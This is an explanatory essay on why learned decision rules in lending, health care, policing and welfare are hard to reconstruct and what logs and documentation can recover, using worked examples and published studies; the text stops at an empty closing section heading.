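# Why learned decision rules are hard to reconstruct, and what audit trails, logs and documentation can recover

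## What it means to reconstruct a learned decision rule

A learned decision rule is a mapping from inputs to outputs that a computer model acquires by training on data. Lenders use such rules to decide who gets credit, and email providers use them to filter spam. Reconstructing one means working out afterwards, from the model and any surviving records, how it treated a case and how it came to treat cases that way. An applicant rejected by a bank may want to do better next time. They may also want to contest a refusal that rests on a false premise, as Lipton (2018) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. An auditor may need to know whether the bank's rule was lawful two years ago. If the rule were a written policy, both would start by reading it. A learned rule has no such text, because a training procedure set its numbers and nobody wrote down what they mean.

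### A written threshold and a learned score

Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants will default on their loans. Its oldest rule, one line in a manual, is to refuse anyone who earns less than $30,000 a year. After ten years, nobody may remember why the figure is $30,000 and not $28,000, but the rule itself is still clear and any clerk can apply it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, give a similar handwritten rule that counts a review as positive if it contains "love" and the word before it is not "don't". They explain that such rules are often replaced by rules learned from data because data and situations change, and because the relevant features interact in more ways than a rule-writer can foresee.

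So the lender replaces its manual with a model, which it retrains every quarter on the latest repayment records. A simple and common choice is logistic regression. The model multiplies each fact about the applicant (x) by a weight (w), adds up the products together with a constant (b), and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

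The weights and the constant are the model's parameters. The online textbook chapter *Logistic Regression* contains a fitted model of default with a single input, the borrower's credit-card balance in dollars. Its constant is −10.6513 and its weight is 0.0054989. The borrowers are simulated, according to *Classification*, another textbook chapter that uses the same data. For an applicant with a balance of $1,600, z is −10.6513 + 0.0054989 × 1,600 = −1.853, which gives a default probability of 13.6 percent. If the lender refuses everyone above 10 percent, it refuses this applicant, and a simple calculation shows that refusals begin at a balance of about $1,537. Only the score is learned, since the 10 percent cut-off is a written rule that someone at the lender chose.

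Here the learned rule is nearly as easy to read as the manual. Lipton reports that the credit-scoring company FICO uses logistic regression for its credit models and gives interpretability as a reason.

Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network as many logistic regressions stacked on top of each other, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. In such a network, the balance no longer has a single weight. It enters many sums, mixed with everything else in the file, so the effect of an extra $100 depends on the rest of the file. Banks have moved toward such networks. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, that the financial company Revolut built for credit scoring, fraud detection and other tasks. According to *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on cash-flow forecasting, the networks were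 trained on 24 billion banking events from 26 million users. The digital bank Nubank compared a network of this general type with boosted decision trees on default prediction. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that the network improved AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above those who repay, by 1.25 percent, and that the bank has deployed such models to more than 100 million users.

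The trees that Nubank used as its baseline are also hard to read. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. According to *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026), the resulting logic can involve thousands of conditions, with no single readable set of rules behind any one prediction. Lipton warns, for similar reasons, against assuming that linear models are legible and networks are not. His strictest test of transparency is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The one-input regression passes easily, but a regression with tens of thousands of inputs fails, and a compact network might do better than that larger regression.

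### Where the parameters come from

Training starts from arbitrary parameters, either zeros or small random numbers, and adjusts them to fit past cases. For each past borrower, the lender holds the inputs and a label, the recorded outcome, which may be wrong. A loss function measures the gap between the prediction and the label. Jurafsky and Martin use the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome. If the model gave a borrower a 13.6 percent chance of default, her loss is 2.0 if she defaulted and 0.15 if she repaid.

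Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the procedure calculates, for every parameter, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the parameter a little that way. In logistic regression the move has a simple form:

change in weight = learning rate × (label − prediction) × input

Jurafsky and Martin work through one training step by hand for a review classifier whose parameters are all zero, with the learning rate, which an engineer chooses, set to 0.1. The review is positive (label 1) and contains three positive words and two negative ones. Zero parameters yield a prediction of 0.5, so the weight on positive words rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15, the weight on negative words by 0.10 and the constant by 0.05. The weight on negative words has moved in the wrong direction, so after this one review, negative words raise the predicted probability that a review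 is positive. It will take more training on negative reviews with many negative words to pull that weight below zero.

A trained weight is the sum of the adjustments made during training, perhaps millions of them, and the individual adjustments can't be recovered from the sum. No example makes a fixed contribution, because the size of each adjustment depends on the model's prediction at that moment and therefore on every earlier adjustment. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) treats this as a feedback loop in which the adjustment to one weight in a neural network depends on the current values of potentially all the others, and in turn changes them.

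Logistic regression is easier to reconstruct in one respect. Its loss has at most one minimum, so gradient descent reaches the same point from any start, and the data and settings determine the rule regardless of the path training took. The loss of a neural network has many low points, and training may settle in one that is not the lowest. Which one it reaches depends on the path, and the final parameters are a poor record of that path.

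A training run is one execution of the training procedure, with its data, data order, settings, software and hardware. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved at one moment of the run. An engineer who keeps only the last checkpoint has the final parameters but no record of the steps that produced them.

Most large models are trained in more than one run. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data or for a new purpose. Revolut's engineers first trained a general network to fill in hidden parts of customers' event histories, then adapted it to credit scoring, either by fitting a simple linear model to its outputs or with light fine-tuning. Some fine-tuning methods update every parameter, while others freeze the original parameters and train a small added set (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Post-training*). A lender that fine-tunes another company's model starts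 with parameters from a training run it did not observe.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of a label. The model produces an output, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The lender might encounter this method in a chatbot that answers applicants' questions. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin describe, people compare alternative answers to the same question, and engineers train a second model to predict those preferences, then use its scores to fine-tune the first. People can say which answer they think is better without knowing how to write a good one. A file of these comparisons therefore records which answers people preferred, but not why, unless someone asked them for their reasons.

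### Four questions under one name

Suppose that in May the lender refused the applicant with the $1,600 balance, and that it has since retrained the model twice. If she complains in November and asks the lender to reconstruct the decision, she could mean any of four things.

She may want to know what the system did, which is the replay question. To answer it, the lender runs her May application through the May version of the model under the same settings. This requires her inputs as they stood then, the parameters of that quarter's model and the cut-off in force. The lender can't use the November model, because it might score the same application at 9 percent and accept her. If the replay returns 13.6 percent, the lender has good evidence that the refusal came from the model rather than a clerk's error. The replay doesn't show which past borrowers made a high balance count against her.

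The function question is what rule the model follows across all inputs. For the one-input regression, two numbers specify the rule completely, so no replay is needed. For a network, each replay shows the output for only one input. The lender can change an applicant's balance to $1,500 and then to $1,400 to see when the refusal turns into an acceptance, but the same changes may affect the next applicant's result differently. Even readable weights require careful interpretation. In an example of Lipton's, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

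The origin question concerns the data and training choices that produced the rule, and a perfect answer to the function question may not answer it. If the lender duplicates every borrower in its file and fits the same plain regression again, it gets the same two numbers, so someone who knows the entire rule cannot tell from it even how many borrowers there were. Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may classify every orange object as a basketball and still score well on further images from the same source. Someone who examined the model might discover this rule, but would have to look at the pictures to learn why it arose. Conversely, a lender with every record and every line of code from a training run can repeat the run and still be unable to state the rule that the resulting network follows.

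The last question, authorization, is who approved the rule or a change to it, and on what grounds. If the lender lowered its cut-off from 15 to 10 percent in April, an applicant at 13.6 percent would go from accepted to refused even though the model had not changed. Someone made that choice, perhaps in a meeting, and studying the model's parameters would not reveal it. Quarterly retraining can also change the rule when the only human decision was to automate the retraining years ago. Only a record of human decisions, such as an audit trail, can establish who was responsible for what.

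Even a well-documented approval contains little information about the rule. According to Stein and Raidl, researchers usually accept a model if it performs well on a test set, which is data they held back from training. A committee can in good faith approve a model on the basis of that score without knowing how it treats a particular kind of applicant.

Responsibility may also extend beyond the lender. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarizes work by Singh, Cobbe and Norval, who use the term "decision provenance" to mean tracing data and decisions through connected systems. They argue that accountability requires this tracing across technical and organizational boundaries, and that inspecting the model alone is not enough. In the lender's case, the tracing could lead to the credit bureau that supplied the balance or to the company that trained the original network.

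### Opacity that survives disclosure

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how an algorithm reaches its results. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds the workings. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code. The third is the scale and character of machine learning, because mathematical optimization over very many dimensions does not match the way people reason and explain.

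Disclosure would remedy secrecy, but companies usually object that it would expose trade secrets or let people game the system. The fear of gaming has some basis in lending. Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio just by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before. But Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that decision-makers can also use claims about trade secrets and gaming to hide bias or careless design, so regulators and courts should not accept them without scrutiny. Technical illiteracy can be remedied by education or by hiring an expert.

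Neither remedy addresses the mismatch that Burrell described. One of her examples is a small neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. A person explaining how to tell a 7 from an 8 would mention a horizontal bar or a closed loop. Burrell displayed the weights of the network's inner units as images and found that the units did not divide the task into parts that a person would recognize. Nothing was secret in this case, and an expert looking at the same weights would be no better able to put the rule into words.

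This opacity makes reconstruction hard even for the people who built the model. Stein and Raidl find it in the training process as well as in the finished model. Engineers who hold the learning algorithm, the settings, the training data and the source code have, in their words, "a complete representation of the learning dynamics", but often still cannot anticipate or explain how a training run behaves. Stein and Raidl call this learning opacity and distinguish it from prediction opacity, which is ignorance of what patterns the finished model encodes. Prediction opacity corresponds closely to the function question. Learning opacity is somewhat broader than the origin question, since it also covers matters such as the speed of training. They also take the term "training-opacity" from Søgaard, which means that experts cannot say, on inspection, how the training data led to the parameters. This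 is closer to what the refused applicant would ask about.

Cofone and Strandburg think that scholars often overstate the importance of technical opacity, because a company can disclose a lot about even the most inscrutable model, including its error rates, the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices. These disclosures may well be enough for a regulator who wants to catch a biased or negligent lender. They also partly explain where the rule came from, but they don't give the applicant the rule that refused her. Lipton cautions that the human decision-makers to whom models are compared are not transparent in any of these senses either, and that the reasons a loan officer gives may have little to do with the process that produced the decision.

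## What past decisions and noisy labels leave in a rule

A lender's training data reflects decisions that staff may have made years ago. Loan officers chose which applicants got loans, and only those applicants have a repayment history. Other staff decided what counted as a default and how carefully to record it. These decisions all affect what a model learns from the data, but the data is a table of inputs and labels that seldom records them. An auditor can therefore have every row and still be wrong about why the model learned a particular rule.

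### A label that stands in for something else

Lenders want to predict who will repay, which is fairly easy to record. But many organizations want to predict something they never measured, so they train their models on something related that they did measure. One of the best-documented cases is in American health care, where hospitals and insurers use commercial models to choose patients for programs that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors.

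Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the scores that one such model gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also had the model's inputs, its label and the patients' medical records. The hospital automatically nominated patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its program, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

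The model was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its label was their total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race as an input, and it predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 percent more chronic conditions in their medical records than White patients (4.8 versus 3.8). Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill they were.

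To measure the effect on the program, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those put forward automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They then trained three new models that differed only in their label. When the label was total cost, 14.1 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black. The share was 21.0 percent with avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 percent with the number of active chronic conditions. Each model was also reasonably good at predicting the other two outcomes, so a developer could have defended any of them on its accuracy.

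The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which cut the difference by 84 percent, to 7,758.

Checking this model only against its own training data would have revealed nothing wrong. The problem became visible because the hospital also kept diagnoses and laboratory results, a second measure of need, and could link them to the same patients. Fixing the model required those records too. The data did not establish why Black patients cost less, so Obermeyer and colleagues turned to earlier research on barriers to getting care, on how doctors treat Black patients and on those patients' trust in the health system. The data also cannot show why the manufacturer chose cost as the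 label. The researchers consider the choice reasonable, since the programs exist partly to save money and the whole industry used the same label, but only the manufacturer's own records could show whether anyone had weighed an alternative.

### Borrowers who never had the chance to default

Even a well-chosen label may be missing for most of the people the rule will be used on. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends to them. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as an example. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit a new crime if released, but they can observe this only for the defendants they release. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026),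 medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias, since at least the 1980s. It arises because doctors order the definitive test only for patients who already seem likely to have the disease.

The missing part can be very large. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files from LendingClub, an American online lender, which contain 390,644 applications from 2012 with a usable result. LendingClub rejected 337,277 of them, or 86 percent. Of the 53,367 loans it issued, 8,644, or 16 percent, ended in default. If LendingClub had approved every application, the default rate would have been 2 percent if all the rejected applicants repaid and 89 percent if none did. Without further assumptions, the files are compatible with any rate in between.

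The two groups' files record the loan amount differently. For issued loans, the amount may already include a reduction by the credit department, while for rejected applications it is the full amount requested. A model that compared the two amounts would partly be detecting this difference in recording.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that Kreditech, a German company that made small consumer loans, granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These loans showed a level of risk that the lender's usual data had missed. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) report that 66 percent of the applicants accepted without scoring were bad risks, compared with 39 percent of the 39,579 accepted in the normal way.

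A model trained and tested only on accepted applicants can therefore look much better than it is. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a test on past accepted borrowers suggested that about 1.4 percent of the applicants the model approved would default. On a representative sample of applicants, the rate was about 21 percent. The underlying difficulty, which D'Amour (2025) describes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the data for evaluating a new decision system come from the system it is meant to improve.

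How much of this an analyst can correct later depends on how the lender made its decisions. In the easier case, acceptance depended only on facts that are in the file. If x stands for those facts and y for whether the applicant would default, the condition is:

P(accepted | x, y) = P(accepted | x)

Kozodoi and colleagues write that a lender that changed its model over time can still assume that two applicants with identical files had the same chance of a loan, whatever their true risk, if it documented every change and knows its approval policy completely. The assumption fails if staff overrode the model for reasons not in the file. In their example, staff reject an applicant because of a court judgment over a debt, although the model had scored the applicant favorably. Judges, too, may see things in a defendant that no database records. For such cases, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic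 Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives only limits on how well an algorithm could do, because the data do not determine a single answer.

If the condition holds, the analyst can give extra weight to accepted borrowers who resemble rejected ones. This can't help with kinds of applicant the lender never accepted, because the data contain no similar borrowers to weight. Kozodoi and colleagues found that reweighting gave, on the whole, no better estimates of a model's performance than ignoring rejected applicants. Their own method fills in each missing outcome many times at random, using an existing estimate of the applicant's risk, and averages the results. With it, the typical error in estimating AUC fell from 0.123 to 0.011. The method requires the lender to have kept its rejected applications, preferably from the same period as the accepted ones and in realistic proportions. The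 researchers needed the randomly approved loans to show that it worked.

Another approach uses disagreement between decision-makers. An applicant whom one loan officer refused might have got a loan from a more lenient colleague, so the lenient officer's borrowers provide some information about the applicants the strict officer rejected. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) examines when this is enough to estimate a model's error rate, and concludes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are overly strong. The approach also requires a record of which officer handled each application, which a lender could easily discard.

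Random approvals avoid most of these assumptions, but they are expensive. About 1,300 of Kreditech's 1,967 unscored loans went to bad risks. The lender must also mark the random loans in its file, because nobody can use them as a check if they can't be told apart from ordinary ones.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Suppose now that the lender has an outcome for everyone, but that some of the outcomes are wrong. A clerk may post a payment to the wrong account, so that a borrower who paid appears as a defaulter, or a default may go unrecorded. Let p be the true default rate in a group of borrowers, b the share of defaults that the lender misses and a the share of repaying borrowers whom it wrongly marks as defaulters. The recorded default rate r is then:

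r = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

For example, two groups of borrowers might make their payments through different companies. In both groups 10 percent default, and the lender records every default. The first company makes few mistakes, so a is 2 percent and the recorded rate is 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 percent. The second makes more, so a is 12 percent and the recorded rate is 20.8 percent. If a model's inputs reveal which company handled a borrower's payments, the model will predict almost twice the risk for the second group. With a cut-off of 15 percent, the lender would accept a typical applicant from the first group and refuse one from the second, though both are equally likely to repay.

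Nobody can discover this from the recorded outcomes. A group in which 20.8 percent really defaulted and the lender made no mistakes would produce the same rate. Solving the formula for the true rate makes the dependence plain:

p = (r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If b is zero and the recorded rate is 20.8 percent, the true rate is 10 percent when a is 12 percent, 16.6 percent when a is 5 percent, and 20.8 percent when a is zero. Data on more borrowers would make r more precise but would not help estimate a. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* reaches the same conclusion for hospital data, calling biased labels "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", and recommends consulting medical experts or running a dedicated study.

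The usual fairness tests don't solve the problem, because they use the same labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that a model can satisfy a fairness requirement on recorded labels while violating it on the true ones. The danger is smaller when the labels have the same error rates in every group, because a model whose own error rates on the recorded labels are equal across groups then also identifies true positives equally often in each group.

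An analyst who cannot measure label errors can still ask how large they would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) does this for COMPAS, a commercial tool American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The available outcome is rearrest, which depends on policing as well as crime. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. A popular explanation was that such gaps follow from different rearrest rates between the groups.

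Fogliato and colleagues therefore assumed that the two groups reoffend at the same rate and that the recorded difference comes from White defendants who reoffended without being caught. These hidden reoffenders would have to make up 12 percent of all White defendants. Most ways of dividing them between the tool's high-risk and low-risk categories made the gaps in error rates larger than the recorded ones. The calculation leaves out false arrests, so a is zero, and treats the records of Black defendants as correct. Fogliato and colleagues call these assumptions implausible but use them to keep the mathematics simple, and they give a more general version in a supplement. Their analysis can't establish how many people reoffended, but it undermines the claim that equal offending would make the disparities disappear.

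The lender can do better if it has kept the documents behind its labels. It could check the bank statements of a random sample of borrowers from each group. In the careless company's group, 108 of the 208 recorded defaults are false, compared with 18 of 118 in the other group, so even a small sample would expose the problem. To estimate b, the lender would also have to check borrowers marked as repaid, because the missed defaults are among them. If it has deleted the statements and kept only the labels, it can't do this check.

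Errors that form a pattern can mislead even a small model, and a large network can also memorize individual wrong labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels on 50,000 training images with random ones. A standard network learned to reproduce every random label, although it did no better than guessing on new images. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for existing errors in ten popular test sets, using software to flag suspicious labels and paying people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average. On images with corrected labels, some small networks did better than larger ones that had outperformed them on the original labels.

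A model that has memorized a wrong label predicts that label, so an engineer can't find the mistake by looking for training cases where the model's prediction differs from the label. The engineer has to train another model without the cases being checked and compare its predictions with their labels, which is possible only if someone has kept the training data.

### Rules that choose their own evidence

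Once a lender puts a model to work, the model's decisions determine which outcomes the lender sees next. If the lender refuses everyone with a card balance above $1,537, it will collect no new repayment records above that figure. The next quarter's regression will still give a default probability for a balance of $1,600 by extrapolating from smaller balances and any older loans, but the lender will have no new loans at that balance to check the estimate against. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs an extreme example in which every model the decision-maker might deploy accepts only one type of applicant, and all of those applicants have the same outcome. However often the decision-maker retrains on accepted applicants, the data contain no outcomes for the others.

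Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analyzed a similar loop mathematically. They studied software that sends police officers to places where earlier records show the most crime, and modeled it as an urn of red and black balls. A red ball stands for a recorded crime in area A and a black ball for one in area B. Each day someone draws a ball at random and puts it back, and its color determines which area the only police officer visits. If the officer finds a crime there, someone adds another ball of that color to the urn. Nobody records crime in the other area that day.

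Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. If 90 of the first 100 balls are red, the officer goes to area A nine days out of ten and finds nine crimes there for every one in area B. The new records repeat the old imbalance, so they don't correct it. Ensign and colleagues use a known result about such urns to show that the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value, whose probabilities depend only on how many balls of each color the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final share between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. An auditor who later finds that 80 percent of recorded crime is in area A can't tell from the counts whether the area has more crime or the software happened to send officers there more often early on.

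When the crime rates differ, the outcome is more predictable and in a sense worse. If the urn holds n_A and n_B balls and an officer finds crime on a visit with probability λ_A or λ_B, the chance that the next added ball belongs to area A is:

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

If A and B start with equal numbers of balls and have crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the chance that the next ball added is A's is 10/21, slightly less than half, so B tends to gain balls faster. The extra balls lead to more visits to B, which produce more records from B. In the long run, the software sends the officer to B practically every day, although a fair division between A and B would be about 48 to 52.

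Ensign and colleagues also used data from Oakland, California, to simulate patrols in the two areas with the most recorded drug crime. Based on estimated drug use, the area with more recorded crime should have received 56.7 percent of the patrols, but under the urn model it received all of them. Including crimes reported by residents reduced the distortion but did not remove it.

The correction is simple if the right records exist. When police go to area A 90 percent of the time and area B 10 percent of the time, the software should discard 90 percent of the crimes they find in A and 10 percent of those they find in B. The chance of visiting A and keeping the record is then 0.9 × 0.1, and the chance for B is 0.1 × 0.9, so the visits no longer favor either area. In the simulations, the urn with this correction appeared to settle at the true proportions. To apply it to old data, an analyst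 needs to know how likely a visit to each area was on each day, as well as what the police found. The correction also assumes that officers notice crime equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work otherwise.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Most outsiders never see the data behind a rule of this kind. An exception is the model that the Dutch city of Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build it. Journalists from the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED spent two years obtaining the version from 2020 and 2021. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes how they did it. The city gave them the source code and eventually the model file, but refused to release the training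 data for privacy reasons. It sent charts of the data instead, and the web page that displayed them turned out to contain the actual rows.

Because the reporters had the model, they could answer much of the function question. The model consisted of 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs. To test the effect of one input, the reporters made copies of the data that differed only in that input, scored everyone in each copy and counted how many people passed the threshold for high risk. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to pass it as people with good Dutch, and women were 1.25 times as likely as men. Age had the strongest influence, with younger people scoring higher. *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the joint article with WIRED that the Pulitzer Center republished, adds that the model used only whether a caseworker had written a comment, not what the comment said. A comment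 that someone showed a desire to achieve results therefore had the same effect as a comment that they showed none.

This was partly due to the training data, which described 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. Only 52 of them were under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample of that size. The model's strongest pattern was therefore based on very few people at younger ages.

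The reporters could get no further because the rows did not include the labels or show how each person had come under investigation. Without the labels, nobody outside the city could check whether investigators had found more fraud among women or people with poor Dutch. According to internal documents, about half of the people in the training data had a recorded violation, compared with about 21 percent of those the city had picked at random. The city had also used anonymous tips and themed checks, such as investigating all young men on welfare in one neighborhood, and later added cases that the model itself had selected. When the reporters asked how it had chosen the people in the training data, the city declined to give details.

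The way people were selected for investigation could have created the patterns that the model learned. In a hypothetical example from Braun and colleagues, tips uncover more fraud than themed checks do, and women are more likely than men to be in the file because of a tip. The model will then associate women with fraud even if women and men cheat equally often. The reporters could show that being female raised a person's score, but they could not tell whether this came from a real difference, from the choice of whom to investigate or from the way investigators recorded what they found.

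The label also put honest mistakes on forms in the same category as deliberate fraud. According to the city, many violations came from a duty to report small changes in income or living situation immediately, through a process that many recipients did not understand. A person with poor Dutch might well make more of these mistakes. If so, the model could have learned to find people who struggle with paperwork. Checking this would require the investigators' case files, because the labels record only yes or no.

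One input was a number for each recipient's native language, and about half of the people had the number 0. Rotterdam's director of income told the reporters that the city did not know what 0 stood for.

Rotterdam had already done the most expensive part of the remedy by investigating some people at random. If the city still has a record of which cases those were, it could use only those cases to compare women with men, and fluent speakers with others, because tips and themed checks did not influence who was included. Someone would also have to reread a sample of those files to separate mistakes from fraud. The reporters could have learned whether either check was still possible from a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was created.

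## Why the same data and code can produce different rules

If the lender has kept the data and code behind its May model but overwritten the parameters, it might run the code again to answer the applicant's complaint. This would recover the one-input regression, because every run ends at the same two numbers. If the model was a neural network, the new one will probably be about as accurate but treat some applicants differently. It might accept the applicant whom the lender refused in May, and nobody could then tell whether the refusal came from the old model or from a clerk's mistake.

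### Many rules with the same accuracy

For most prediction tasks, a whole set of models does nearly as well as the best one. Researchers call this a Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Let H be a class of models, such as all linear ones, err(h) the share of cases that model h gets wrong, h* the model with the lowest error and ε a margin that the analyst chooses. The set is then:

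R(ε) = { h in H : err(h) ≤ err(h*) + ε }

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) measures the margin from a reference model instead of from the best one. This is convenient for auditors, who usually start with a model already in use.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, introduced two measures of how much the models in such a set contradict a baseline model h₀. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set gives a different prediction from the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the lender replaced the baseline with one other model from the set. For n people with inputs xᵢ:

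ambiguity = (1/n) Σᵢ max over h in R(ε) of 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

discrepancy = max over h in R(ε) of (1/n) Σᵢ 1[h(xᵢ) ≠ h₀(xᵢ)]

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. The formulas differ only in where the maximum appears, so ambiguity allows a different rival model for each person, while discrepancy requires the same rival for everybody.

In a simple example, three models predict whether each of 100 loan applicants will default or repay. Model A is wrong about applicants 1 to 10, model B about 11 to 20 and model C about 21 to 30, so all three are 90 percent accurate and agree on the other 70 applicants. If the lender switches from A to B, the predictions for applicants 1 to 20 change. If it switches to C instead, the predictions for 1 to 10 and 21 to 30 change. Either switch changes 20 predictions, so the discrepancy is 20 percent. But 30 applicants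 would get a different prediction from B, C or both, so the ambiguity is 30 percent.

The discrepancy in this example is also the highest possible at this accuracy. Two models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong, and Marx and colleagues prove that the discrepancy is at most 2 × err(h₀) + ε, which here is 2 × 10 + 0 = 20 percent.

They then measured both quantities on real data about criminal defendants. For each defendant, they searched for the most accurate linear model that contradicted the baseline's prediction for that person, and counted the person as ambiguous if this model's error was within the margin. On the COMPAS data that ProPublica had collected, the best linear model mispredicted rearrest in 32.7 percent of cases. With a margin of one percentage point, the discrepancy was 17 percent and the ambiguity 44 percent. Across eight datasets, the ambiguity ranged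 from 4 to 53 percent. In the data on violent rearrest, it was 72.9 percent for African Americans and 37.2 percent for white defendants. When they looked for the models with the smallest racial gap in accuracy, 102 competing models still remained.

A casual check can miss much of this ambiguity. Marx and colleagues also fitted 1,100 ordinary logistic regressions with different settings and found an ambiguity of only 10 percent, compared with 44 percent from the full search on the same data. Each of those regressions is easy to repeat from its data and settings. But the data alone do not determine which settings the lender used, so its regression can be reliably repeated only if the lender recorded them.

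*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) found more agreement in a similar task. It studied RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. The study assembled 78 alternative scoring rules with similar accuracy and error rates across groups. The rules weighted the same facts quite differently, but two rules picked at random agreed about a randomly chosen person 91 percent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 percent of people. Most of the rest were close to the cut-off.

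One reason may be that every rule had to satisfy extra conditions, such as never lowering a person's score because of an adverse fact. Marx and colleagues also looked for a contradiction about each person, which Singh and Castillo did not. They propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the rules assigns. An auditor would need all 78 rules to reconstruct such a decision, although each score would still come from a single readable rule.

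These figures weaken the usual defense of a model's decisions, though they don't show that any particular decision was wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites work by Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who speak of a "crisis of justifiability". If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant, the lender can't justify the refusal by pointing to the model's accuracy.

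### Equal on the test, different in use

Even if the retrained network matched the test score the lender recorded in May, that would not show that the lender had recovered the old rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data from the same source as the training data. These models may behave very differently on data from other sources.

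Underspecification can give each training run different flaws, whereas a misleading pattern in the data tends to produce the same flaw every time. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. The ink did predict cancer in those images, so any accurate model would tend to use it, and retraining would reproduce the flaw.

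They tested this on a system that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in the random numbers used at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the versions predicted probabilities that matched the true frequencies about equally well on all four familiar camera types, but how well they matched clearly differed between the two versions on the fifth.

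In another experiment, they trained 50 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the standard test averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. Accuracy on heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's standard score was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these copies. Similarly, two networks with identical scores in May could lead the lender to refuse quite different people once it opened branches in a new region.

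### How a rounding error becomes a different model

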